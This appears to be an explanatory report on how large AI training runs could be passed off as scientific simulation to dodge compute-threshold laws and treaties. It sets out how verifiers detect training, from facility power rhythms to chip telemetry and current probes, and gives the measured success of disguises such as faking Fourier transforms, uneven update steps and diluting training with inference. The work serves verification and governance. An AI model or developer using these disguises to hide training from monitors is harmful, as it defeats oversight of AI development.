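# Disguising undeclared AI training as scientific simulation

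## Training runs, scientific simulations and rules on training

Disguising AI training as scientific simulation is a way to evade rules on AI development. Some laws and proposed treaties require developers to declare, limit or stop training runs above a certain size. To check compliance, an outside verifier would have to find out what large collections of chips are computing. Many of those chips, such as the graphics processors (GPUs) that train language models, are also used to simulate proteins, oceans and stars. Someone with access to them could train a model and declare the work to be a simulation. How well a verifier could tell the two apart depends first on what the chips do in each case.

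### One training step

A neural network is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights by repeating the same short routine, often hundreds of thousands of times.

The routine starts with the forward pass. The chips take a batch of examples, which for a large language model contains millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and pass it through the network layer by layer. Nearly all the work in each layer is matrix multiplication. The network ends with a prediction of each next token, and a single number, the loss, measures how wrong the predictions were. The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse and computes each weight's gradient, which is how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Each layer now needs two matrix products instead of one, the first to compute the gradients of its own weights and the second to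 carry the error back to the previous layer, so the backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) treats this ratio as a physical constraint on anyone hiding a training run, because the extra operations flip more transistors and use more energy whatever the job is called.

Large training runs split each batch across thousands of chips, so each chip finishes its backward pass with gradients from only its own share. The chips then exchange gradients and average them. The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, adjusts every weight slightly, and the next batch begins.

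Chips draw less power while they wait for one another's gradients, because they are computing less. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models this in synthetic data, with parameters from published measurements, as a fall of about 30% that recurs roughly once a second. This pattern depends on many chips pausing together. On a single busy A100, an older Nvidia chip, it changed a draw of about 370 watts by only a few watts.

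The arithmetic of a whole run is easy to estimate. Each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token in the forward pass, and twice that in the backward pass. For a model with N weights and D training tokens the total is therefore about

C ≈ 6 × N × D

floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of them one addition or multiplication of numbers in a computer's version of scientific notation. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put it at 3 × 10^24. Most rules on training turn on this total.

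### One simulation time step

A conventional simulation holds a description of a physical state and uses known equations to calculate the state a moment later. It has no examples to learn from.

In molecular dynamics the state is the position and velocity of every atom in, say, a protein surrounded by water. The program computes the force F on each atom from the atoms around it, then moves the atom by Newton's second law. In one common scheme an atom of mass m at position x with velocity v goes to

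x(t + Δt) = x(t) + v(t)Δt + F(t)Δt² / 2m

and the program then updates the velocity in a similar way. The time step Δt is typically one or two femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second), so a single microsecond of protein motion takes at least 500 million steps. On a large machine each processor looks after one region of space, and it sends its neighbours the positions of the atoms near their shared boundary. A few quantities involve every processor. Temperature and total energy are global sums, and the long-range electrical forces usually require a Fourier transform, which moves data between many processors at once.

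A climate model has the same basic structure. It divides the atmosphere and ocean into cells, each with a temperature, a pressure, a humidity or salinity, and a wind or current. One step may cover a few seconds or half an hour of simulated time, depending on cell size. The program computes the flow between adjacent cells, then the effects of sunlight, cloud and rain in each column of air. Processors exchange data for the cells along the edges of their regions. The program uses global sums to check that the model has not gained or lost mass or energy, and some methods of solving the equations need these sums at every step.

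| | Training a language model | Molecular dynamics | Climate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric format | Mostly 16-bit, increasingly 8-bit, with 32-bit for sensitive sums | On GPUs mostly 32-bit, with more precise sums | Traditionally 64-bit; some models now largely 32-bit |
| Memory use | Very large: about 16 bytes per weight in a common set-up, plus intermediate results | Small: the positions and velocities of a million atoms fit in 50 megabytes | Moderate to large; memory speed often limits the run |
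| Communication | Bulky exchange of gradients among all chips at each step | Small, very frequent exchanges with neighbours; Fourier transforms; global sums | Edge cells to neighbours; small global sums |
| Output | Saved weights and a record of the loss | Paths of atoms; restart files (saved states from which a run can continue) | Maps of physical quantities over time; restart files |

Most of these entries describe habits that could change. Molecular dynamics already uses narrower number formats than climate modelling traditionally has, and a developer could train in a wider format than usual, though training would be slower. Memory use is harder to reduce. The 16 bytes per weight hold the weight, its gradient, a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages that the optimiser keeps. A model with 70 billion weights therefore needs about 1.1 terabytes, the full memory of fourteen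 80-gigabyte chips, before the chips store any intermediate results.

### Which rules turn on training compute

Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 Nvidia H100 chips would take around a week to perform 10^22 training operations. At that rate, 10^24 operations would take 1,600 chips a week, and 10^26 would take about 12,000 chips three months.

The best-known threshold, 10^26, comes from US Executive Order 14110. From October 2023 the order required developers to tell the federal government about training runs above that size, as Rahman and Tajdari recount. The White House rescinded it in January 2025. Three states have since adopted the number. California's threshold covers the original run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, according to a guide by the law firm Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The act has applied since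 1 January 2026, according to a note by another law firm, Steptoe, *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. New York and Illinois use nearly the same definition, and their acts take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firms Davis Polk and Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

All three states limit the rule to models with broad training data and general uses. A network that only forecasts the weather would not be covered, however much compute its training took. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. This exemption matters here because universities also use simulation heavily.

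The European Union sets its threshold ten times lower. Under *Article 51* in the European Commission's online text of the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and so to pose systemic risk. A lower, indicative figure of 10^23 helps to decide whether a model is general-purpose, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final guidelines. The EU's 2026 amendment postponed other parts of the act but kept the original timetable for the duties for these models, according to the National Law Review. The Commission's AI Office has had its full powers of investigation and enforcement since 2 August 2026, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

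None of these threshold laws requires anyone to monitor what chips are running. They rely on developers to count their own training compute. *Article 52* in the European Commission's text requires a model's provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission can also designate a model it discovers by other means, but the article gives it no way to find one. The state laws require developers to publish safety documents and report incidents. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes furthest, requiring a yearly independent audit from 2028, but the audit covers a large developer's compliance with the act and so depends on the company already admitting that it is a large developer. Other laws, especially export controls, might still attach monitoring conditions to particular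 chips or sites.

Proposed treaties would go much further. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for international agreements or for ways of verifying them, and find that four set thresholds:

- Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10^24 operations, slightly less than DeepSeek-V3 took, and monitor it from 10^22. They would also ban more than 10^23 operations of further training on an existing model.
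- *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Al Ramiah and colleagues, would set the ban at 10^25.
- *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) would both ban training above 10^27 and require a licence from 10^25.

The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose also sets a monitoring threshold of 16 H100s. Many university clusters used only for physics would exceed it.

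A threshold on training compute gives developers a reason to label training as simulation. None of these laws requires a report on a simulation that uses 10^26 operations, but all of their duties apply when a developer uses the same number to train a general-purpose model.

### What a verifier could go on

The brief *Verification of Frontier AI* by the UN Scientific Advisory Board states that self-reporting by developers does not replace outside verification. Besides a declaration, the verifier has several kinds of evidence, and can rely on each about as far as it trusts whoever controls that evidence.

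| Evidence | What it records | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's word | The declared use of the chips, and when | The operator, who may be repeating what a tenant claimed |
| Job logs | Who used which chips, for how long, under what job name | The operator; the tenant chooses the name and the program |
| Telemetry | Power, temperature, memory use, clock speeds and data traffic, as the chip reports them | The operator, unless the hardware protects the readings |
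| Off-chip sensors | Electricity use of a chip, rack or building | The verifier, if it can seal the device and inspect the wiring |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Ideally both sides, after each has vetted the device |

Job logs cost almost nothing because they already exist. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) note that companies renting out computing power collect billing records and basic technical data for their own purposes. They argue that this data is probably enough to classify some kinds of work and to estimate how much compute a customer has used. Confirming finer details, such as the type of training data, would require access to the customer's code and data.

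Rahman and Tajdari use nine telemetry readings that Nvidia chips report once a second without measurably slowing their work. A classifier (a program that sorts measurements into training and other work) reached 98.2% accuracy overall on these readings, though it did worse against the hardest disguises.

Off-chip sensors remove the need to trust the chip's own reporting, but a power meter alone leaves room for a lot of hidden work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) measures this hidden work in units of one machine's worth. Even when the verifier knows the declared number format, the readings leave room for at least 0.41 of a machine, with an upper bound of 1.16. The upper bound falls to 0.059 when the verifier can also observe the chip's operating point and re-run declared work, and the hidden work is one of two measured types. These are strong conditions, so the result supports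 using power readings together with other evidence.

Network taps could reveal far more, because training on many chips has to move gradients between them. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) caution that nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of the devices they describe, and that the strongest taps would need redesigned hardware around the chip. They also discuss security features inside the chip, which could log what it ran, and evidence from people, gathered through whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence work. Evidence from people matters for this disguise because, as Baker and colleagues note, those who could know of a violation include staff on a legitimate project that someone has altered to hide another one. In this case, those staff would be the scientists whose simulation serves as the cover.

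This literature is mostly about how to tell what an AI workload is doing, and it covers simulations only briefly. Baker and colleagues discuss non-AI work on AI chips in a short appendix. They suggest that the operator could move the simulation to other kinds of chip, or do the task with a neural network so that the usual AI checks apply. The verifier could develop a protocol for checking the simulation itself, or classify the work from its code or data movements. If the work is not sensitive, the verifier could inspect it directly, without techniques that protect secrets. This last option seems underrated, since much science is published anyway.

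### Three possible evaders

A tenant rents or receives time on somebody else's machine. Rahman and Tajdari assume that this evader controls only its own programs, while the operator controls the operating system, the layer that divides the machine among users, and the hardware. If the operator is honest, its logs and telemetry are therefore good evidence. The tenant can choose what to run and what to call it, and can split a run among several providers so that no single provider runs a job above the threshold. On a public research machine, the tenant would be a scientist with an allocation of computing time.

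A complicit operator controls the whole software stack and the job schedule, so its logs are weak evidence. To use telemetry against such an operator, Rahman and Tajdari need hardware that guarantees the operator cannot switch off or alter the readings, or send invented ones to the verifier. Software on the machine cannot provide either guarantee. Rahman and Tajdari find that evasion strategies for one kind of evader transfer reasonably well to the other, since both are constrained by the energy that training uses.

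A state can do all that and also pressure the people and companies around the machine. Baker and colleagues set a standard meant to hold against states determined to conceal violations, so they must account for backdoors in chips, employees whom the state watches or intimidates, and secrecy so tight that every accomplice lies. Experts disagree widely about whether hardware checks could work between states. The UN board reports estimates that range from saying it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to saying it is impossible.

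A state might also avoid the need for a disguise by training on hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents when a state actively conceals them. A state would need to pass training off as simulation only on chips that the verifier already knows about. Koopmanschap and Barten are fairly optimistic about known chips, partly because a verifier left in doubt could, as a last resort, have the power cut. On a scientific machine, cutting the power would also stop the honest simulations.

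## What counts as training disguised as simulation

A run is training disguised as simulation when three things are true of it:

1. It fits the weights of a learned model.
2. The operator or tenant claims its machine time as simulation.
3. A true declaration would have triggered a duty, such as reporting the run, asking permission for it or stopping it.

A learned model here is any program that gets its adjustable numbers by fitting them to data, whatever the fitting method. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues likewise defines a training run as any process that optimises an AI's parameters, whether by gradients or by other kinds of search and learning.

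A verifier cannot always tell from physical measurements alone whether a run has fitted any weights. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a signature check, which compares the current flowing into a chip with earlier recordings of the declared work. Some of the test runs performed the full training computation but discarded each update, so the weights never changed. The check flagged these runs just as it flagged real training. To tell the two apart, a verifier would need other evidence, such as the saved weights.

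The claim can be a job name, a line in a grant application or a formal declaration to a treaty body. It need not be a deliberate lie. An operator who believes and repeats a tenant's false claim passes on the disguise but is not the evader. Intent matters for deciding on a penalty, but a verifier has to find the false claim first.

Whether there is a duty depends on the rule. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a model trained with 10^24 operations only to model weather or physical systems. It falls outside the EU's rules for general-purpose models, while a language model of the same size probably falls inside them. For a run of 2 × 10^24 operations, the duties would be roughly these:

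| Rule | Language model | Model that only forecasts weather |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Ban | Ban, unless the treaty's technical body grants an exemption |
| EU AI Act | Documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, once the model is on the market | None |
| California, New York and Illinois | None | None |

A European weather centre would therefore gain nothing under the AI Act by hiding such a model. Under the draft treaty it might.

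### What the definition leaves out

An honest simulation fits no weights, so any alarm it sets off is a false positive. An alarm from Kimpson's check means only that the chip ran something unlike the declared work. The alarm was on 99.8% of the time when the chip ran undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI. A physicist who switched to an unrecorded program could also set it off. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which inspectors investigate and which may have an innocent explanation.

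A false claim of simulation might also hide something other than training, such as a tenant mining cryptocurrency and calling it astrophysics. Baker and colleagues point out that if a rule forbids only certain AI development, the verifier only has to rule out that development and does not have to confirm what operators say about other uses of their chips. Confirming the claimed simulation is one way to rule it out, and may sometimes be the easiest.

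A scientific institute that trains a forecasting network and says so is not disguising anything, even if its chips behave exactly like a language-model developer's. The exemption for narrow models gives developers an incentive to tell a related lie, declaring a weather network while training a language model. That lie falls outside the definition because the developer admits to training. The verifier would then have to distinguish one kind of training from another, rather than training from simulation.

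An operator can split a training run into parts that each stay under a threshold without labeling any of them falsely, though an evader could combine splitting with a false label. Under the definition, the size of the whole run counts. Forged telemetry is false evidence that an operator could use to support the claim that training is simulation, or any other claim.

An operator who hides chips makes no claim about their use. Koopmanschap and Barten treat undeclared capacity and violations inside monitored facilities as separate problems. They expect hidden sites to become harder to find as the compute needed for a violation falls. Scher and colleagues, however, list "every supercomputer" among the clusters that governments would have to declare, so most scientific machines would be known.

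### Weather data assimilation

A weather forecast has to start from a complete description of the atmosphere, but observations cover only part of it. Many weather centres fill the gaps with a method called 4D-Var. The program takes a first guess, usually from the previous forecast, runs the weather model forwards through a window of several hours and compares the result with the observations made in that time. It then looks for the starting state x that minimises

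J(x) = ½ (x − x_b)ᵀ B⁻¹ (x − x_b) + ½ Σₖ (yₖ − Hₖ(Mₖ(x)))ᵀ Rₖ⁻¹ (yₖ − Hₖ(Mₖ(x)))

Here x_b is the first guess, Mₖ(x) is the model's state at time k when it starts from x, Hₖ converts that state into what the instruments would have measured, and yₖ is what they did measure. The matrices B and Rₖ describe the expected errors in the guess and in the observations. J is large when the starting state is far from the guess or leads to weather that doesn't match the observations.

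To reduce J, the program needs the gradient of J with respect to every number in x, which may contain many millions of numbers. The adjoint, a companion to the weather model, computes this gradient by using the chain rule to carry the mismatches backwards through the time steps, like the backward pass in training. The program then adjusts x and repeats the cycle.

4D-Var therefore has a counterpart to each of the three phases of a training step that Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, look for in a chip's power draw. It can also run on the same software as training. *4D-Var using Hessian approximation and backpropagation* (2024) presents a version that gets its gradients from JAX, a library that many developers use to train neural networks, instead of from a hand-written adjoint. The method worked on simplified physical models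 and on a learned model that stood in for the physics.

That last variant is the hardest to judge because the program backpropagates through a learned model. But it changes only the starting state, not the model's weights, so this is not training. It produces an estimate of the weather at one moment, which the next cycle replaces.

*Adjoint-Matching Neural Network Surrogates for Fast 4D-Var Data Assimilation* (2021) describes a method that does count as training, because it fits the weights of a neural network that replaces the physical model. The loss includes a penalty when the network's derivatives differ from the physical model's adjoint. If a weather centre declared this work as data assimilation, whether that was a disguise would depend on whether the training was large enough to trigger a duty to declare it. A verifier reading the code would therefore have to find out which numbers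 the program updates, since a backward pass is weak evidence of training.

### Force fields trained during a simulation

Molecular dynamics needs the force on every atom at every step. Quantum-mechanical calculations give accurate forces but are very slow, so chemists often train a model, called a force field, to predict those forces. Some train it while the simulation is running.

The program uses quantum calculations for the first few steps and fits a force field to the results. From then on, the force field predicts the forces and estimates the error in its predictions. The program moves the atoms using these forces until the estimated error exceeds a threshold. It then does a new quantum calculation, adds the result to the training data and refits the force field before continuing.

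This can save a lot of work. *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (2026), a review of such methods, reports that one widely used program skipped more than 99% of the quantum calculations during training. In another case, a half-microsecond simulation of lithium needed only about 50 extra quantum calculations. *Interfacial Behavior from the Atomic Blueprint* (2025) used the approach on silica surfaces, in training runs of 20,000 steps each. Some of these force fields are statistical models other than neural networks, but *On-the-Fly Fine-Tuning of Foundational Neural Network Potentials* (2025) applies the idea to neural networks.

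Such a run fits the weights of a learned model, and a chemist might declare it simply as "molecular dynamics", but its size and purpose keep it from being a disguise. Suppose a network with 10 million weights learns from a billion examples of an atom and its surroundings. The formula C ≈ 6 × N × D gives 6 × 10^16 operations. Even if the network's design multiplied that by a hundred, the total would be less than a thousandth of the 10^22 at which Scher and colleagues would start monitoring. Under the EU's guidelines, a model that can only predict forces between atoms would not be general-purpose anyway.

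The case still matters for how a verifier words its questions. A form that offers only "simulation" or "training" would push honest chemists to answer falsely. They also couldn't say in advance exactly when the training will happen. In *On-the-fly Δ-machine learned force fields for warm dense matter* (2026), a study of magnesium, the program resets the error threshold after each refit, so the timing depends on how the simulated atoms move. A better form would ask for a rough estimate of the operations used for fitting.

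### Reinforcement learning in a physics simulator

Robots can learn to walk in simulation before anyone builds them. A neural network, called the policy, takes the simulated robot's joint angles and speeds as input and outputs commands for its motors. The simulator calculates how the body moves over the next time step, then returns new readings and a reward, such as a score for distance covered. Thousands of simulated robots may do this at once. After a batch of steps, the optimiser changes the policy's weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely, and the simulation starts again with the new policy.

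The job is training because its product is a set of weights, even though every time step is a real simulation and physics may take up most of the machine time. Calling it "physics simulation" would accurately describe most of its operations but would be misleading about the job as a whole.

This would rarely matter for an ordinary walking robot. By the same formula, training a policy with a million weights on ten billion steps takes about 6 × 10^16 operations, not counting the physics simulation or any reuse of the data. The EU guidelines would also probably treat such a policy like their example of a model that only plays chess or video games, which is not general-purpose.

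The answer changes if the policy is a large language model that learns engineering by testing its designs in a simulator. California counts reinforcement learning towards its threshold, so a developer who declared a large enough run of this kind as simulation would be disguising training.

It is less clear how to count the simulator's own operations. For most general-purpose models, the European Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to changing the weights. For the 10^25 threshold, it generally counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This broader count seems to include the simulator's steps, but the Commission's guidelines do not mention simulators. They do exclude the compute used to train helper models, such as those that estimate how good an action is.

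### Simulations that only produce training data

A fluid-dynamics simulation is not disguised training, even if it runs for months only to produce examples that a neural network will later learn from. The chips update no weights during the run, so "simulation" accurately describes what they do.

The operations may nevertheless belong in the later model's total. For the 10^25 threshold, the European Commission counts the compute used to generate training data that is not publicly accessible, including data the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count. The wording refers to the forward passes of AI models, so it is unclear whether a physics program counts, though the general rule about capabilities suggests that it does. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would also count the compute used to train a larger model that supplies data to a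 smaller one, which the Commission leaves out.

Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^24 operations training a general-purpose model and another 4 × 10^24 on private simulations to generate its training data. If the simulations count, the total is 1.2 × 10^25 and the model is over the EU threshold. Leaving them out would then under-report the model's compute, and monitoring the chips would not reveal the omission, because the chips did run simulations. The verifier would have to trace where the training data came from.

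### The argument that science gives cover

An evader could hide training behind many kinds of work. The argument that science makes especially good cover has five premises:

1. Some simulations look like training to the verifier.
2. To spare scientists, the verifier tolerates such signals.
3. An evader can bring training inside what the verifier tolerates.
4. Doing so costs the evader less than it gains.
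5. No other evidence contradicts the claim of simulation.

Whether simulations look like training depends on the instrument the verifier uses. The detector in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* looks for a persistent cycle in a facility's power use, and other work with a similar cycle can trigger it. A reliable record of which numbers a program updates would make the two much easier to tell apart. If no simulation resembled training on the verifier's instruments, the verifier could investigate every training-like signal on a scientific machine without troubling honest users. An evader could still try to remove the signs of training, but labelling the work as simulation would hide it no better than any other label.

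Verifiers are under pressure to tolerate doubtful signals because even a low false-alarm rate can flag many honest jobs. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other runs. If those rates held on a research machine with 1,000 honest jobs and one hidden training run, the verifier would probably catch the hidden run but would also flag about 31 honest jobs. Requiring stronger evidence for an alarm would flag fewer honest jobs but miss more training. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator to prefer catching every training run, and a company renting out chips to prefer leaving its customers alone.

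If the verifier stops every doubtful job, simulation no longer provides cover for training, but honest scientists may have their work stopped too. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues takes this approach, requiring chips to stay off whenever the verifier cannot get enough assurance about their use. An easy way to follow up alarms would be better, because the verifier could then investigate doubtful jobs without stopping them.

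A verifier that tolerates some training-like simulations might still reject a large training run. A weather centre runs 4D-Var for a limited time on a regular schedule, whereas a large training run may keep thousands of chips busy for months. A classifier accepts anything that looks sufficiently unlike training, but a signature check accepts only work that resembles the declared simulation, and Kimpson argues that this resemblance is harder to fake. If training cannot fit within the tolerated range, the evader has to settle for a smaller run or find another way to evade detection.

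The cost of the disguise includes slower training, extra compute, machine time for any real simulation that serves as cover, and the risk of getting caught. Let V be what the finished model is worth to the evader after ordinary training costs, E the extra cost of the disguise, L the penalty and p the chance of detection before the run ends. If detection also means losing the model, the disguise pays when

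(1 − p)V − pL > E

A better disguise may lower the chance of being caught on any given day but also make the run longer. Suppose it doubles the compute needed, so a 30-day run takes 60 days on the same chips. If the verifier had an independent 5% chance of catching the run each day, the overall chance would rise from 79% to 95%. Real daily chances are not independent, since a disguise that gets past a sensor today may well get past it tomorrow. If the drawbacks outweigh the gain, a company or tenant would have little reason to use the disguise, even if it is technically possible. This protects less against a state, which might value the model enough to accept almost any drawback.

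Finally, the verifier may have evidence besides the chips' signals. A real simulation produces results to examine and restart files to run again, and training has to save its weights somewhere. If this evidence contradicts the claim that the chips ran a simulation, the disguise fails even if the signals match a simulation's perfectly.

The evidence does not have to cover every job. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes compute accounting, in which an operator shows that too little unverified chip time remains for a violation. By the earlier estimate, 1,600 H100s need about a week to perform 10^24 training operations. If the verifier had confirmed that 95% of their time went to simulation, the same training would take about 20 weeks in the remaining 5%. This works only if the simulations needed all the time claimed for them,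 so the verifier would have to check how long the declared work takes as well as whether it happened.

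## How closely training can resemble a simulation

Simulation can disguise training only if the verifier's instruments cannot reliably distinguish the two. Three studies from 2026 tested such instruments, one on the power supply of a whole facility, one on the telemetry of individual chips and one on the cable that feeds a single chip. All three detected undisguised training easily, and most disguises failed. But the researchers compared training mainly with inference (running a finished model, as a chatbot does) and included very little scientific computing.

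### The rhythm of training in a facility's power

A meter on a facility's power input records only the total draw. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham search that total for the drop that recurs with each exchange of gradients. The repeated drops produce a peak near 1 hertz (once a second) in the spectrum of the power readings. An overheating chip or a congested network can slow every training step for seconds or hours. This moves the peak, so a test at one fixed frequency misses it.

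Their detector follows the peak instead. It takes five minutes of readings and works in four steps:

1. It cuts the readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and computes the spectrum of each.
2. It divides the band from 0.3 to 1.7 hertz into 23 narrow bins. For each bin it calculates L, the logarithm of the power in that bin divided by the median for the frame. L is large where a peak stands out.
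3. It searches for the path through the frames, with one bin per frame, that gives the highest score V.
4. It reports training if V is above a threshold.

The score is

V = (1/36) × [ Σⱼ L(kⱼ, j) − Σⱼ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

where kⱼ is the number of the bin that the path goes through in frame j. The second sum takes away one point for every bin that the path moves between frames. A path can therefore follow a real peak as it drifts, but gains little by jumping between random ones. Kimpson, Baker and Graham set the threshold so that it gave false alarms on 1% of readings from a facility whose main work was inference.

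At that threshold, the detector detected all the training when its rhythm varied by up to 0.4 hertz, and 96% at the largest variation tested. The detection rate of a fixed-frequency test fell from 98% to 59% with a variation of only 0.1 hertz. An ordinary meter is sufficient if it takes at least two readings a second and averages over no more than half a second.

All these readings are synthetic. Nobody had been able to check the training part of the underlying model in detail against a real facility, because facilities keep such data private. Kimpson, Baker and Graham devised the inference part themselves and did not check it against measured power. The 96% is therefore a prediction of what a real meter would achieve.

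Comparing training with inference matters even more for scientific machines. In the paper's model, the mix of requests to an AI service changes from moment to moment, so inference has no steady rhythm. A simulation may well have a steady rhythm, because it repeats the same time step over and over.

To test other rhythms, Kimpson, Baker and Graham generated power readings for five loads that train no model. One was an ordinary non-AI program with a training-like cycle, and another was a chip's own power controller switching back and forth. They tried three classifiers that use features of the readings beyond the path score. Each classified all five loads as training at least 97% of the time. This was expected, since the loads were built to have training-like cycles, but it illustrates that even better software must give the same verdict on two loads with the same power readings.

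Whether real simulations have a training-like cycle depends partly on how fast they run. A molecular dynamics program that simulates 100 nanoseconds a day in two-femtosecond steps takes about 580 steps a second, far above the detector's band. A climate model that simulates one year a day in five-minute steps takes about 1.2 steps a second, which is within the band. The climate model would set off the detector only if its power draw also rose and fell clearly with each step, which the study did not test. A fast simulation might also have a slow cycle if it regularly stops to save its results.

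A verifier could list the rhythms at each facility that have innocent causes and ignore them, as gravitational-wave astronomers do with noise from their instruments. However, Kimpson, Baker and Graham point out that an operator who knows the list could move the rhythm of training to a frequency on it. A scientific machine with many users might need a long list, which would give the operator more frequencies at which to hide training.

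### What hiding the rhythm costs

Kimpson, Baker and Graham tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm, at 46 settings in all. The detector still caught at least 95% of the training at 43 of those settings. It did worst when the operator made the training steps very uneven.

The strongest version of this concealment hid training in 73% of five-minute readings. It did not slow the chips down, but it made training less efficient. In a small experiment, a language model with 30 million weights needed 93% more compute than ordinary training to reach the same loss. Adjusting the training settings in the evader's favour reduced this to 81%. At those rates, a 30-day run on a fixed set of chips would take 54 to 58 days. The increase might be different for a large model.

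A verifier can also watch for much longer than five minutes. When the detector combined its scores over time, it caught 44% of the runs that used the strongest concealment within an hour and 87% within a simulated day, with a false alarm rate of 0.1% per run. The extra weeks of training would not let this test catch all the others, because in 25 of the 200 simulated runs the evidence did not build up at all.

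Batteries between the chips and the meter could also hide the rhythm by smoothing the load. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* does not model a battery large enough to flatten the load completely. Datacentres may install smoothing equipment for honest reasons, since large swings in demand cause problems for the electricity grid. The verifier could put a second meter between the batteries and the chips.

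All these detection rates assume that the honest work is inference. If honest simulations had rhythms of their own, the verifier would have to raise the threshold to keep false alarms at 1%. That would make training easier to hide, though the study gives no way to estimate by how much.

### Telling training apart at the chip

Measurements taken closer to the chip contain much more than one slow rhythm. Rahman and Tajdari recorded telemetry from 1,404 runs, totalling about 117 GPU-hours, on nine Nvidia GPU models ranging from a laptop chip to the B200, a large datacentre chip. For each 30-second window, they computed 166 quantities, such as the average power, how quickly memory filled up and whether the power draw repeated itself. They gave these to a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees.

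The 98.2% accuracy mentioned earlier was measured on runs that were not used to fit the classifier. The researchers also tested the classifier on new hardware by fitting it to eight GPU models and testing it on the ninth. On undisguised workloads, it was at least 99.4% accurate for every GPU model. A verifier could therefore probably use one classifier at many sites, provided that the workloads there resembled those in the study.

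Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 instead of relying on telemetry, and took about 10 million readings a second for five seconds at a time. Their 930 recordings of undisguised work covered 25 non-AI tasks and 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion weights. A random forest sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy when tested on models left out of the fitting. The very fast readings were mostly unnecessary, since accuracy was still 94.6% at about 38,000 readings a second.

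The clearest sign of training was the optimiser's update of the weights. During the update, the chip spends most of its time moving numbers in and out of memory and does comparatively little arithmetic, so the current dips and its spectrum changes. Neither inference nor a conventional simulation has such an update. But a simulation may have other phases that mostly move data, and these could conceivably look similar.

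Such a probe would require physical access to the hardware, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect that the verifier would probably have to monitor the site continuously.

### How well disguises worked

Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of disguise over five rounds. After each round they added the latest disguises to the classifier's examples, then tried to evade it again. They also fitted the classifier to all the disguises but one and tested it on that one, to estimate how well it would detect a tactic the verifier had never seen. It caught 92.2% on average. Gargiulo and Kulp used a similar method for four disguises and measured how much each one slowed training.

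| Disguise | Study | Detected after fitting to honest work only | Detected after fitting to other disguises too | Training speed lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training that imitates Fourier transforms or cryptocurrency mining | Rahman and Tajdari | 18–27% | 99.1% | – |
| Training with very little memory | Rahman and Tajdari | 18% | 98.2% | – |
| Disguised training on several chips | Rahman and Tajdari | 72–100% | 99.6–100% | – |
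| Hardest case on one chip | Rahman and Tajdari | – | 43% | – |
| Splitting up the weight updates | Gargiulo and Kulp | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Slowing the work down | Gargiulo and Kulp | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Diluting training with inference | Gargiulo and Kulp | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| Diluting the training of a small add-on | Gargiulo and Kulp | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |

The closest example in either study of training disguised as science is the imitation of Fourier transforms, which many simulations use to break a signal or field into waves of different lengths. A classifier fitted only to undisguised workloads missed most of this imitation, but it caught nearly all of it after Rahman and Tajdari fitted it to other disguises. The imitation apparently changed the most obvious readings and left other traces of training in place. A verifier should therefore fit its classifier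 to examples of disguised training, including disguises unrelated to science, before relying on it.

In the hardest case, the evader knew how an earlier version of the classifier worked. The evader trained only a small add-on to an existing model, using low-rank adaptation, and surrounded this training with a lot of inference. The classifier caught 43% of the disguised training, or 100% after being trained on examples of this disguise. Such training cannot replace the original training of a large model, but it could still matter under a rule like the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which also limits further training of existing models.

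Large runs need many chips, and disguises did badly in tests with multiple chips. Chips that exchange gradients produce extra traffic, which the evader also has to explain or conceal. The largest test used eight chips in one machine, while a frontier run uses thousands across many machines. Rahman and Tajdari expect large runs to remain distinctive because their chips must communicate so much, but they have not tested this. They also did not test evaders who write their own low-level chip code.

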